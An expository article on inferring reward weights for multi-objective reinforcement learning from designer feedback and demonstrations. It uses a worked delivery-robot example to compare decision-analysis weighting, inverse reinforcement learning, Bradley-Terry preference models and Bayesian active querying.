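# Learning reward weights from feedback on whole trajectories, and whether they match what the designer meant

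## Weighted objectives, trajectory feedback and designer intent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward) after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers have used it to train robots, game players and language models. Most practical tasks involve more than one objective. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) lists financial portfolios, which balance risk against return, and autonomous cars, which balance fuel costs, efficiency and safety. Designers commonly multiply the score for each objective by a weight and add the results into a single reward. The weights determine how much of one objective the agent will give up for another.

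Specifying those weights by hand is difficult. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) cites Michael Littman and co-authors, who found it hard to decide how large a penalty to give for a scuffed wall or a dropped fork. Researchers therefore try to infer the weights from people's demonstrations of the task or their judgements of complete runs. A reward learned this way can agree with every recorded judgement and still get the designer's intended trade-off wrong.

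### The weighted sum

At each step, the agent is in some state *s* and takes an action *a*, which leads to a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one complete run. For a language model, this is a whole response or a whole episode of tool use. A feature is a measured quantity included in the reward, such as the number of parcels delivered.

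Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, a software library for learning rewards from preferences, give the standard derivation. Let φ(s, a) be the list of feature values at one step and *w* the list of weights. The reward for the step is w·φ(s, a), meaning each feature times its weight, added up. Since the weights stay the same throughout the run, they come out of the sum over steps:

R(trajectory) = Σ w·φ(s, a) = w·Σ φ(s, a) = w·Φ(trajectory)

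Here Φ is the vector of feature totals for the whole run, and R is the return. Many definitions also shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ. With γ = 1, a parcel counts the same at any point in the run.

Two runs with the same totals therefore have the same return, whatever happened inside them. A person can also judge a run that never took place. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) do this for pandemic policy in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*. They make up pairs of totals, such as few critical cases under a long strict lockdown and more cases under looser rules, and collect preferences between them without running a simulation.

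Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the order of the trajectories and the best policy stay the same. In geometric terms, as Shi and Knox (2026) put it in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, only the direction of the weight vector matters, which leaves *n* features with *n* − 1 free numbers. These numbers are ratios of weights, and each ratio is an exchange rate, such as how many parcels are worth one broken object. Abel and Ho (2026) make the same point about single rewards in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. A reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences that the whole reward function expresses.

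The weight on an objective depends on the units used to measure it. Suppose a reward subtracts 1.8 for each broken object, and each object costs $20 to replace. If an engineer measures breakages in dollars instead, the weight falls to 0.09 per dollar, but the robot's priorities stay the same. A table of weights therefore can't be interpreted without the units. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* attributes much of the difficulty of choosing weights to differences in unit and scale.

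### A delivery robot

Take a robot that earns 1 for each parcel it delivers and loses *b* for each object it breaks on the way. Delivering parcels is its main task and keeping things intact a side objective. There are two features and so one free number, *b*. The designer's intended value is 1.8. Four trajectories will do for most purposes:

| Trajectory | Parcels | Breakages | Return | Return at b = 1.8 |
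|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 10 − 2b | 6.4 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7.0 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| D | 8 | 1 | 8 − b | 6.2 |

Now suppose nobody knows *b*, and the designer can only say which of two runs is better. She prefers B to A, so three extra parcels were not worth two breakages. Under a weighted sum, that means 7 > 10 − 2*b*, so *b* > 1.5. She also prefers D to C, so two extra parcels were worth one breakage. That means 8 − *b* > 6, so *b* < 2. Together, her two answers put *b* between 1.5 and 2.

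The same thing happens with any number of features. Preferring trajectory 1 to trajectory 2 means that w·(Φ₁ − Φ₂) > 0, and Shi and Knox describe each such answer as a plane through the origin that rules out the weight vectors on one side. A sincere answer of "equally good" is more informative because it gives an equation instead of an inequality. If the designer had been exactly indifferent between A and B, *b* would have been 1.5 and the search would have ended.

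### Feedback on whole runs

People can judge whole trajectories by rating, comparing or ranking them. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines a rating as a score for one trajectory, either on a scale of 1 to 10 or simply as good or bad, and a comparison as a judgement that one trajectory is better than, worse than or equal to another. A ranking puts several trajectories in order. These methods are used mainly because they do not require a person to label every state and action, but the resulting feedback does not show which step led to the judgement.

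If the designer could report exact returns, scores would probably be the most informative kind of feedback. Her 6.4 for trajectory A would give b = 1.8 at once. But people actually report something like "7 out of 10", on a private scale whose zero and spacing are unknown. Metz and colleagues fit the predicted return directly to the rating, as though the two shared a scale. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) more cautiously treats ratings as ordinal, so that an 8 is better than a 6 by an unknown amount. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a score for an episode does not evaluate particular features, so a 6 might reflect the breakages or the shortage of parcels.

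Success labels are coarser. If the designer passes A and B and fails C and D, and a pass means a return above some fixed threshold, then A and B must both have higher returns than C and D, which puts *b* between 1 and 2. The labels don't show whether A or B was the better run, the comparison that raised the lower bound to 1.5.

A comparison shows which of two runs is better, but not by how much. Bıyık and colleagues note that it carries at most one bit of information, though they also report that ratings put more mental load on users than comparisons and rankings do. A comparison can also reveal nothing about the feature that matters. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) give the example of a robot that can cross a room either over a rug or around it. A person who picks the path around the rug rules out every reward under which crossing the rug is good. Since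 both paths end at the goal, the choice doesn't show how much the goal is worth. Similarly, comparing the delivery robot's runs B and C reveals nothing about *b*, because neither run broke anything and B wins at any value of *b*.

A full ranking of four runs contains six pairwise comparisons, but how much it narrows the weights depends on which runs are in it. The designer ranks A, B, C and D in the order B, A, D, C. Together, the six pairs give b > 1.5 and b < 2, the same bounds as the two comparisons she had already made.

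### What counts as a match

Designer intent here means the trade-offs the designer would endorse on seeing the outcomes, which may differ from what she wrote down. If she had set b = 1 and then found the resulting state of the hallway unacceptable, b = 1 would not have been her intent. Jeon and colleagues treat even a hand-written reward as one more piece of evidence about the reward a person has in mind.

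Abel and colleagues separate the task from its expression with a pair of characters: Alice, who has something in mind for a learning agent, Bob, and must find a reward that will get him to do it. Bob might be said to have the right reward if its weights are Alice's weights, if it puts trajectories in Alice's order, or if training on it produces the behaviour that training on hers would have produced. These come apart quickly. The returns under three wrong values of *b*, and under the intended one, are as follows:

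| b | A | B | C | D | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 7.6 | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | A, B, D, C |
| 1.6 | 6.8 | 7 | 6 | 6.4 | B, A, D, C |
| 1.8 (intended) | 6.4 | 7 | 6 | 6.2 | B, A, D, C |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 5 | B, C, D, A |

The strictest standard is that the learned reward has **the same weights** as the intended one, up to rescaling. Weights of 10 per parcel and 18 per breakage, for example, are the intended reward on a different scale, so the numerical distance between two rewards is a poor measure of how much they disagree. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that two rewards can be far apart and order all policies alike, or close together and order them in opposite ways. Even on a fixed scale, b = 1.4 and b = 1.6 are close, yet A has the highest return under one and B under the other.

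**The same ranking.** A weight of 1.6 is wrong, but it ranks these four runs correctly. Much recent work judges rewards by their rankings. Shi and Knox call a reward human-aligned when it adheres to a given preference ordering over trajectories, and Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, define reward alignment as the extent to which a reward function preserves a person's preferences. However, agreement is guaranteed only for the trajectories someone has checked. For example, a run with 12 parcels and 3 breakages has a return of 7.2 at a weight of 1.6 and beats every run in the table, but at 1.8 its return is 6.6 and it loses to B.

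The gap widens when outcomes are uncertain. Muslimani and colleagues give a driving example in which a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0, and a crash −50. A policy that arrives safely nine times in ten and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 4, so it beats staying parked. If the crash is changed to −500, the three outcomes keep their order, but the risky policy now averages −41 and staying parked is better. A ranking of the three outcomes therefore can't distinguish the two rewards.

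One way to judge a learned reward is by whether training on it produces the behaviour the designer wants. With b = 3, the order of the four runs is badly off, but a robot that can choose freely among them will still pick B, as the designer wants. With b = 1.2, it picks A. The usual measure here is regret, the return an agent loses under the intended reward by optimising a different one. Picking A gives a regret of 7 − 6.4 = 0.6. For a finished product in a fixed setting, this may be the only standard that matters. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) argue in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that there is often no need to identify a reward uniquely, because any reward consistent with the data will do if all such rewards lead to the same outcome in the application.

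There are two reasons to want more than that. The first is that settings change. If a blocked corridor rules out B, the intended reward sends the robot to A but a reward with b = 3 sends it to C, so a weight that had looked harmless produces a regret of 0.4. The second is that real training often stops short of the best policy, which is why Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole order of policies and not just the best one. Abel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid world. Most designers would care whether an agent that fails to reach the goal walks into a fire or stands still at the start, but a task stated only as "reach the goal as fast as possible" does not distinguish the two.

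### When preferences fit into a reward

The designer's preferences discussed so far can all be expressed by some reward. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions under which the hypothesis holds. Its theorem covers rewards that depend only on the latest step, known as Markov rewards, and requires preferences over trajectories, and over gambles between trajectories, to obey five axioms.

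Four of these are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classical conditions for expected utility. Given any two options, the designer either prefers one or considers them equally good. If she prefers one option to a second, and the second to a third, she prefers the first to the third. If she prefers one option to another, she still does when each is mixed with the same chance of some third outcome. For any three options in order of preference, some gamble between the best and the worst is as good as the middle one. The fifth axiom, which concerns time, says that adding the same step to the start of two histories may shrink the gap in preference between them, but only by a discount factor specific to that step.

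With no discounting, the fifth axiom reduces to a condition that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, call additivity. They admit that additivity is difficult to interpret, but it has a consequence that is easier to check. If part of a run is already fixed, the designer can ignore that part when she decides what should happen in the rest. A designer who would barely mind one broken cup in a shift but be furious at a second fails this test, because the right amount of care in the afternoon depends on what happened in the morning. Abel and colleagues prove that no Markov reward can express some tasks, whether a task is described as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of trajectories. In their simplest example, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, but it doesn't matter which. No Markov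 reward over grid positions makes exactly those policies the best.

The usual way around this limitation is to add the missing history to the state. If the robot's state includes the number of breakages so far, the reward can penalize the second broken cup more than the first. For finite environments, Abel and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that either constructs a reward for the task or reports that none exists. Some preferences, such as strict priorities that no weighted sum can express, are hard to capture in a reward for other reasons.

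Assuming that reward is a weighted sum of chosen features goes further than the hypothesis, though, because the axioms guarantee only that some reward over steps exists, not that anyone has measured the right quantities. If the designer minds a broken vase far more than a broken mug, but the robot's log records only "objects broken", no value of *b* is correct, and more feedback will just produce a compromise between the weight for vases and the weight for mugs. Shi and Knox therefore add two stages before fitting weights. They ask why each stated objective matters until they reach fundamental ones ("avoid traffic" becomes "minimize time"), then choose measurable stand-ins for those, such as trip duration in seconds or cost in dollars. They take this approach from Ralph Keeney's 1992 decision analysis book *Value-Focused Thinking*.

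## Weights from interviews and expert demonstrations, before 2010

Keeney had worked on weights long before that book. In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), he and Howard Raiffa gave the standard account of multi-attribute utility theory, which lets an analyst interview someone about a hard choice and turn the answers into a formula. Decision analysts call a feature an attribute. The analyst puts each attribute on a common scale, often with 0 for the worst value among the options and 1 for the best, and adds up the scaled values with weights:

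v(option) = k₁·v₁(option) + k₂·v₂(option) + …

Each weight *k* is therefore the worth of a swing, the analysts' term for a move from the worst value to the best. Strictly, this formula is a value function, which covers only outcomes that are certain, while a utility function also covers gambles.

### Swing weighting

Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, describes the usual interview. Applied to the delivery robot's four runs, where parcels range from 6 to 10 and breakages from 2 to 0, it goes like this:

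1. The designer imagines the worst combination, 6 parcels and 2 breakages.
2. She chooses which feature she would first move to its best level. Four more parcels are worth 4 to her and two fewer breakages 3.6, so she picks parcels, and the analyst gives that swing a weight of 100.
3. She judges the other swing against the first. A consistent answer is 90.
4. The analyst rescales the weights to add up to 1, which gives 0.53 and 0.47.

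To get a reward from these weights, an engineer divides each one by the range of its attribute. This gives 100/4 = 25 per parcel and 90/2 = 45 per breakage, so *b* = 45/25 = 1.8, the intended value.

Without the ranges, the division is impossible. A designer who says only that "safety is twice as important as delivery" could mean any of these:

| What she is comparing | b | Best run |
|---|---|---|
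| One breakage with one parcel | 2 | B |
| 2 breakages with 4 parcels | 4 | B |
| 10 breakages with 4 parcels | 0.8 | A |

In the last case she is imagining a disastrous shift with ten breakages, and an engineer who takes her answer literally builds a robot that breaks two objects to deliver three extra parcels.

### People adjust too little to the range

Suppose the robot moves to a busier building where a run can break up to four objects. The swing in breakages is twice as large, so its weight should double from 90 to 180, while the weight for parcels stays at 100. If the designer gives 90 again, *b* falls to 0.9.

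People do roughly this. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are importance weights sensitive to the range of alternatives*, asked about apartments and sites for a gas plant and found almost no adjustment. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, tested two methods of getting weights, and people adjusted less than the theory requires with both. Their range sensitivity index is the change people make in a weight's odds, k/(1 − k), divided by the change they should make, so 0 means they ignored the range and 1 means they adjusted fully. Monat gives their results as 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. In the busier building, the odds should rise from 0.9 to 1.8, but a designer with an index of 0.34 would raise them to only about 1.2. *b* would then be about 1.2, and the robot would prefer A to B.

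How the analyst asks the question makes a large difference. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods in two experiments. Baron (2000) describes the set-up in *Measuring value tradeoffs*. People weighed a job's starting salary, which ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, against its vacation, which ranged either from 10 to 20 days or from 5 to 25. Some stated the importance of each range directly, and others gave swing weights. In the trade-off method, people changed one end of the more important range, for instance by lowering the top salary, until the two ranges mattered equally. The table applies Fischer's indices, as Monat reports them, to the busier building, assuming that the designer's weights were right in the old one.

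| Method | Range sensitivity index | Resulting b | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct importance | 0.12 | 1.0 | A |
| Swing weights | 0.62 | 1.46 | A |
| Trade-offs | 0.63–0.78 | 1.47–1.60 | A or B |

We don't know how far job-seekers' errors carry over to robot designers, but even the better methods leave errors big enough to change what the robot does. Baron quotes Keeney himself calling undersensitivity to range "the most common critical mistake."

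Monat, by contrast, thinks people have a fixed sense of how much each attribute matters, so analysts should fix the scale instead of asking people to revise their weights. In his example, a buyer puts 70% of the weight on price and chooses among three cars priced within $200 of each other. Stretching those prices over the full 0–10 scale gives the cheapest car a score of 7 and the best car 3, although the best car is better on everything but price. With an index as high as 0.62, the cheapest car still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94. When Monat put a similar choice to 42 people, their swing weights led 14% to prefer the cheapest car to a better one costing $100 more, while importance weights on a fixed scale led nobody to. But Monat himself decided which car ought to win, so the experiment shows agreement with his judgement more than accuracy.

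Asking people directly for an exchange rate also fails to give a stable weight. Baron asked 53 people how much they would pay to save an hour's travel when buying a CD player or a television, and how far they would travel to save money. Their average answers valued an hour at about $16 when the question was about paying to save time on a $90 CD player, and at about $76 when it was about travelling to save $60 on a $330 television. Weights also shift in real purchases. *Range-dependent attribute weighting in consumer choice* (2022) found in a laboratory experiment that people bought more when price increases widened the range of prices on offer, as if each dollar counted for less.

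### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain people's observed behaviour, rather than asking them for weights. According to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), research on preference elicitation mostly deals with single decisions, whereas inverse reinforcement learning deals with sequences of them.

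Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, first characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. Many rewards usually meet this condition. The summary *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives their simplest example, a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal under that reward, so it explains any behaviour by the expert.

Ruling out the zero reward still leaves many rewards that fit. If the designer steers the robot herself and produces run B, then B must be at least as good as A, so *b* is at least 1.5. The demonstration sets no upper limit, because she would have driven the same way with *b* = 1.8 or *b* = 50. Later work has established exactly which rewards such data can distinguish. Ng and Russell chose among the rewards that fit with a heuristic, preferring one that made the observed policy score as far above the alternatives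 as possible. Linear programming finds such a reward efficiently, but the demonstration doesn't support their assumption that an expert's choices are clearly better than the alternatives.

### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way around the problem. Their example was highway driving, which they could do competently without being able to write down a reward for "driving well". They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights *w*, and defined the feature expectations of a policy π as the discounted feature totals it collects on average:

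μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)]

The expected return of the policy is then w·μ(π), for the same reason that the weights came out of the sum for a single run. Now let μ_E be the expert's feature expectations, and suppose that some policy π comes within a distance ε of them. Then

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The first step follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, since the dot product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths. The second holds because Abbeel and Ng require the absolute values of the weights to sum to at most 1, which keeps the length of *w* at 1 or below. Rescaling the weights to meet this limit does not change which policy is best. For example, if a robot averages 7.1 parcels and 0.05 breakages and the expert averages 7 and 0, the distance between them is 0.11. The robot's return is then within 0.11 of the expert's whether the expert cares mostly about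 parcels or mostly about breakages.

The algorithm that finds such a policy alternates between guessing a reward and training on it:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is ε or less, stop.
4. Otherwise, train a policy on these weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

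At the end, the designer can look through the collection and pick a policy she likes. Or the program can choose a policy at random before each run, with probabilities that bring the average close to μ_E.

In the delivery robot example, suppose the features are undiscounted totals, the demonstration is B, and the algorithm starts with A. The weights that give B the widest margin over A are in the ratio of −3 per parcel to −2 per breakage. This reward is absurd because it penalises deliveries, and the best run under it is C. When B has to outscore both A and C, the weights become 1 per parcel and −2 per breakage. The best run is now B, which matches the expert, so the algorithm stops.

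The algorithm stops with *b* = 2, close to the designer's true value of 1.8. It would also have stopped at 2 if her *b* had been 1.6 or 50, because her demonstration would have been the same. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their guarantee depends on matching the features, and that the algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly". The later commentary *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the guessed reward as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the policies tried so far.

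Ng and Russell had to choose among the rewards that fit the expert's behavior, but Abbeel and Ng could leave that choice open, because a policy that matches the expert's features does about as well as the expert under all of those rewards. They also proved that their algorithm stops after a number of rounds that depends on the number of features, not the number of states. Their bound on the number of demonstrations is very conservative. With fifteen features, it requires about 19,000 demonstrations to guarantee, with 95% probability, a loss of no more than a tenth of the maximum return.

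In practice they needed far fewer. In a simulated car, they demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, including a "nice" style that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. After 30 rounds, they inspected the policies and picked one for each style, and each drove roughly as demonstrated. Their weights also looked sensible, with a collision weighted −0.077 in the nice style and +0.234 in the nasty one.

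The weights look much less sensible as exchange rates between features. The nice driver's reward gives 0.0318 for each tenth of a second in the right lane and 0.0078 for the middle lane, so about a third of a second in the right lane instead of the middle lane makes up for a tenth of a second in collision. The paper prints weights for only six of the fifteen features, so the full reward may encourage somewhat less reckless driving. The policy hardly ever crashed, because it seldom had to choose between a lane and a crash in this simulator.

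### New environments and imperfect experts

The guarantee covers only the environment in which the expert gave the demonstration. If the blocked corridor rules out run B again, C is the run whose totals are closest to B's, so a robot that simply matches features makes the same mistake as the one with *b* = 3. The learned weights don't help either, because *b* = 2 gives all three remaining runs a return of 6. To choose among them, the robot needs the exchange rate, which the matching algorithm never had to find.

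One drawback of copying the expert's actions directly is that the robot may learn poor behaviour in states the expert avoids, because it has little data from them (Szepesvári, 2012). Indirect methods such as inverse reinforcement learning instead assume that the expert acts optimally. Abbeel and Ng's bound does not need that assumption, but it guarantees only the expert's level of performance. If the designer is clumsy with the controls and produces D, with its one breakage, a robot that matches her will also break one object per run.

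Inferring weights from D is even harder, because no value of *b* makes D the best run. D beats B only if *b* is below 1, and it beats A only if *b* is above 2. A method that requires the expert to be optimal therefore has no sensible answer.

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and co-authors introduced in 2008, deals with both this and the surplus of solutions. Many different distributions over runs have the same average features, as Oh notes in lecture slides on the method. Ziebart and co-authors choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that assumes least beyond those averages. In the simplest case, where actions have predictable results, a run's probability is then proportional to the exponential of its return:

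P(trajectory) ∝ exp(w·Φ(trajectory))

With *b* = 1.8, the designer would produce B 42% of the time, A 23%, D 19% and C 16%, so an occasional D is now unsurprising. To fit the weights, the program raises the weight of any feature that the demonstrators collect more of than the model predicts, and lowers the weight of any they collect less of, until the averages agree. Doubling both weights raises B's share to 61%, so the overall scale of the weights now measures how reliably the demonstrator picks good runs. Ziebart and co-authors fitted such a model to over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from Pittsburgh taxi drivers to learn which roads the drivers prefer. A later version also handles chance events in the environment. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) call it the most popular formulation in the field.

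However, the model treats mistakes as random. If the designer breaks an object on most runs because the controls are bad, the fitted *b* will be too low, because her clumsiness looks like indifference in the data. Ramachandran and Amir had proposed another approach in 2007, which combines prior knowledge with the expert's actions to produce a probability distribution over rewards. The distribution at least shows which rewards are still uncertain. For example, after a perfect expert demonstrates B once, values of *b* above 1.5 would have the same relative probabilities as before.

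### Demonstrations with several objectives

Researchers later applied these ideas to agents whose objectives have explicit weights. In *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Mannion and Mason (2023) first train an agent that takes the weights as input and acts according to them. They run it with many sets of weights, record the total rewards it collects, and train a neural network to infer the weights from those totals. They also add wasted steps to three quarters of these examples so that the network learns to handle imperfect demonstrations.

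One test was Deep Sea Treasure, a small grid game in which an agent chooses among ten treasures, and the more valuable ones take longer to reach. The network gave a correct weight for all ten, while two older methods, one of them a version of Abbeel and Ng's, did so for eight or nine. But Lu and colleagues count an answer as correct if it falls anywhere in the interval of weights that leads to the same treasure. For the largest treasure, the weight on treasure can be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.0, with the remainder on time. At 0.51, one unit of treasure is worth about one time step, and at 0.99 it is worth 99. The network answered 0.75, close to the middle of the interval, as expected of a network trained to minimise squared error on evenly spread examples.

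In a second game, an agent collects items near a road with moving cars. For a cautious style of play, the true weights were 0.01 on time and 0.09 on breaking traffic rules, and the network inferred 0.04 for both. The squared error is tiny, but a step onto the road carries the same penalty as nine steps of delay under the true weights and only one under the inferred weights. All the demonstrators in these experiments were trained agents whose weights were already known, and Lu and colleagues leave inference from human demonstrations to future work.

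## Weights from judgements of whole trajectories, from 2011

Learning from demonstrations requires someone who can do the task, and for some robots nobody can. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, worked on swarms of small robots. An engineer can hardly put herself in the place of one robot in a swarm, and she usually doesn't know how each robot should behave for the swarm to succeed. But she can watch two attempts and tell which was better. Their method repeats four steps:

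1. The robot demonstrates a policy.
2. The expert ranks it against the earlier ones.
3. A program fits a weighted sum of features to the ranking.
4. The robot uses this estimate to search for better policies by itself, with a bonus for policies unlike those it has already shown, and picks the next one to demonstrate.

In a simulated maze, the robot reached the goal after showing the expert 39 policies on average, compared with 140 when the search relied on the expert's rankings alone. The expert in these tests was another program, which preferred whichever policy came closer to the goal or got there sooner. The features were fewer than a thousand groups of similar sensor and motor readings, and a policy's total for each group was the share of time it spent in that group. Akrour and colleagues point out that the weight on a group can rise or fall as better policies appear. Such weights can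 guide a search, but a designer can't read a trade-off from them because the groups have no names. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) later added an active choice of what to show the expert.

In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) thought people would find short clips easier to compare than whole solutions. Both clips start from the same state, and in a bicycle simulator they last only a few seconds. The expert picks the clip that looks more like the behaviour she wants. The program infers a policy directly from her answers, so again there are no weights on objectives to inspect.

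Demonstrating a task on a robot arm is also hard, because the arm has many joints. In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) therefore ask the user only for a trajectory slightly better than the one the robot proposes. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) gives the example of moving a carton of eggs. The robot ranks three trajectories, and the user clicks on one that is better than the top-ranked one because it keeps the eggs upright and close to the table. The program then adds the difference between the two trajectories' features to the weights.

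Suppose the delivery robot starts with weights of 10 per parcel and −1 per breakage. It proposes A, and the designer clicks on B, which has three fewer parcels and two fewer breakages. The program therefore adds −3 to the parcel weight and −2 to the breakage weight. After three such corrections the weights are 1 and −7, and the robot proposes B. The designer has nothing left to correct, so *b* stays at 7. Jain and colleagues prove that their algorithm's regret shrinks as fast as it would if the algorithm learned from optimal trajectories, but a robot can have low regret with a badly wrong exchange rate, as it could with Abbeel and Ng's method.

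### The Bradley-Terry model

A designer who prefers B to A today might say the opposite tomorrow, especially if she finds the two runs about equally good. Most methods describe this inconsistency with a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Applied to trajectories, it makes the chance of preferring one run to another depend only on the difference in their returns:

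P(1 over 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·(Φ₁ − Φ₂)))

Equal returns give a 50% chance of preferring either run, a difference of 1 gives a 73% chance of preferring the run with the higher return, and a difference of 5 gives a 99% chance. With the designer's true value of 1.8, B's return is 0.6 higher than A's, so she would prefer B 65% of the time. She would prefer D to C only 55% of the time. Later experiments found that people do not judge runs quite like this, but the model is still the usual starting point.

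To fit the weights, a program minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the answer that the person actually chose:

loss = −Σ [y·log P + (1 − y)·log(1 − P)]

Here P is the model's probability that the first run wins, and *y* is 1 if the person preferred the first run and 0 if she preferred the second. Minimising this loss is the same as maximising the probability of all her answers together. (Soft-TAC, a more recent loss, is a smoothed measure of agreement with a person's ranking.) Each step of the fitting changes the weights by

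step size × (y − P) × (Φ₁ − Φ₂)

so a surprising answer moves them further than an expected one. If *b* starts at 1, the model gives "B over A" a probability of 0.27. With a step size of 0.1, that one answer changes the weights from 1 and −1 to 0.78 and −1.15, and *b* rises to 1.47.

If the designer's two answers, B over A and D over C, are both correct, *b* must be between 1.5 and 2. But if the program holds the weight per parcel at 1, the loss is lowest at *b* = 2.04, where C has a slightly higher return than D, contradicting the second answer. This happens because the model assigns a high probability to mistakes at this scale, and raising *b* from 2 to 2.04 reduces the loss on "B over A" by more than it increases the loss on "D over C".

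If the program can change both weights, it can satisfy both answers and then keep lowering the loss by making the weights larger, since larger weights mean a more reliable judge. As it does this, the ratio approaches 1.67. Akrour and colleagues' fit doesn't use probabilities but gives the same ratio. It finds the smallest weights that put each preferred policy at least 1 ahead, with a penalty for falling short. When that penalty is high enough, the two answers give weights of 3 per parcel and −5 per breakage.

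These values of *b*, 1.67 and 2.04, come from the same two answers. With so little data, the assumption about how reliably the designer judges matters as much as her answers.

### Keeping track of the uncertainty

A single best fit hides how many other weights would fit nearly as well. Bayesian methods give every candidate a probability instead. After each answer, they multiply the candidate's probability by the chance that a designer with those weights would have given that answer, and rescale so that the total is 1:

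p(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) · p(w)

Suppose *b* can only be 1, 2 or 4, and all three are equally likely at first.

| | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Chance of answering "B over A" | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| After "B over A" | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Chance of answering "D over C" | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| After "D over C" | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.17 |

After the first answer, the largest value is the most likely, because nothing so far suggests an upper limit. The second answer provides one, and the candidate closest to 1.8 becomes the most likely. But the program still gives a probability of 0.29 to *b* = 1, and if that value is right, the robot should choose A.

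This result also depends on how reliable the designer's choices are. If differences in return counted three times as much in her choices, the same two answers would raise the probability of *b* = 2 to 0.91.

Real weights can take any value, so programs keep a large sample of weight vectors instead of a table. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) uses 1,000 vectors, each with length at most 1.

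The update also fits Shi and Knox's picture of answers as planes that cut the space of weights. With two features, each plane is a line, and a weight vector can point in any direction around a circle. If the designer never makes mistakes, "B over A" leaves 180 of the 360 degrees, and "D over C" leaves only 7 of those. Under the Bradley-Terry model, vectors that disagree with an answer become less probable but are not ruled out, so later answers can outweigh a mistaken one.

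The second cut was so large partly by luck. A program that assigned equal probability to all 180 remaining degrees would have given the answer "D over C" only a 4% chance. The opposite answer would have left 173 degrees.

### Choosing the questions

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, had the program choose its own questions. They were concerned that a learned reward depends heavily on which trajectories and environments the person saw. Their program constructs two new trajectories that the robot could carry out, choosing the pair for which the person's answer is expected to remove the most volume from the space of weights. It scores each pair by the answer that would remove less. In a driving simulator, this approached the intended reward faster than methods that did not choose or construct their questions.

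Volume removal has a flaw, which the example with three candidate values of *b* illustrates. Before rescaling, the answer "B over A" would leave 0.66 of the total probability and "A over B" would leave 0.34, so the question comparing A and B scores 0.34. The table gives the score of every possible question under volume removal and under a better measure.

| Question | Volume removed by the worse answer | Expected information (bits) |
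|---|---|---|
| A or C | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| A or B | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| C or D, or A or D | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| B or D | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| B or C | 0.27 | 0 |
| A or an identical copy of A | 0.50 | 0 |

Comparing trajectory A with itself gets the highest volume score. The designer would have to choose at random whatever the weights are, so either answer halves the probability of every candidate set of weights, and rescaling then restores the original probabilities.

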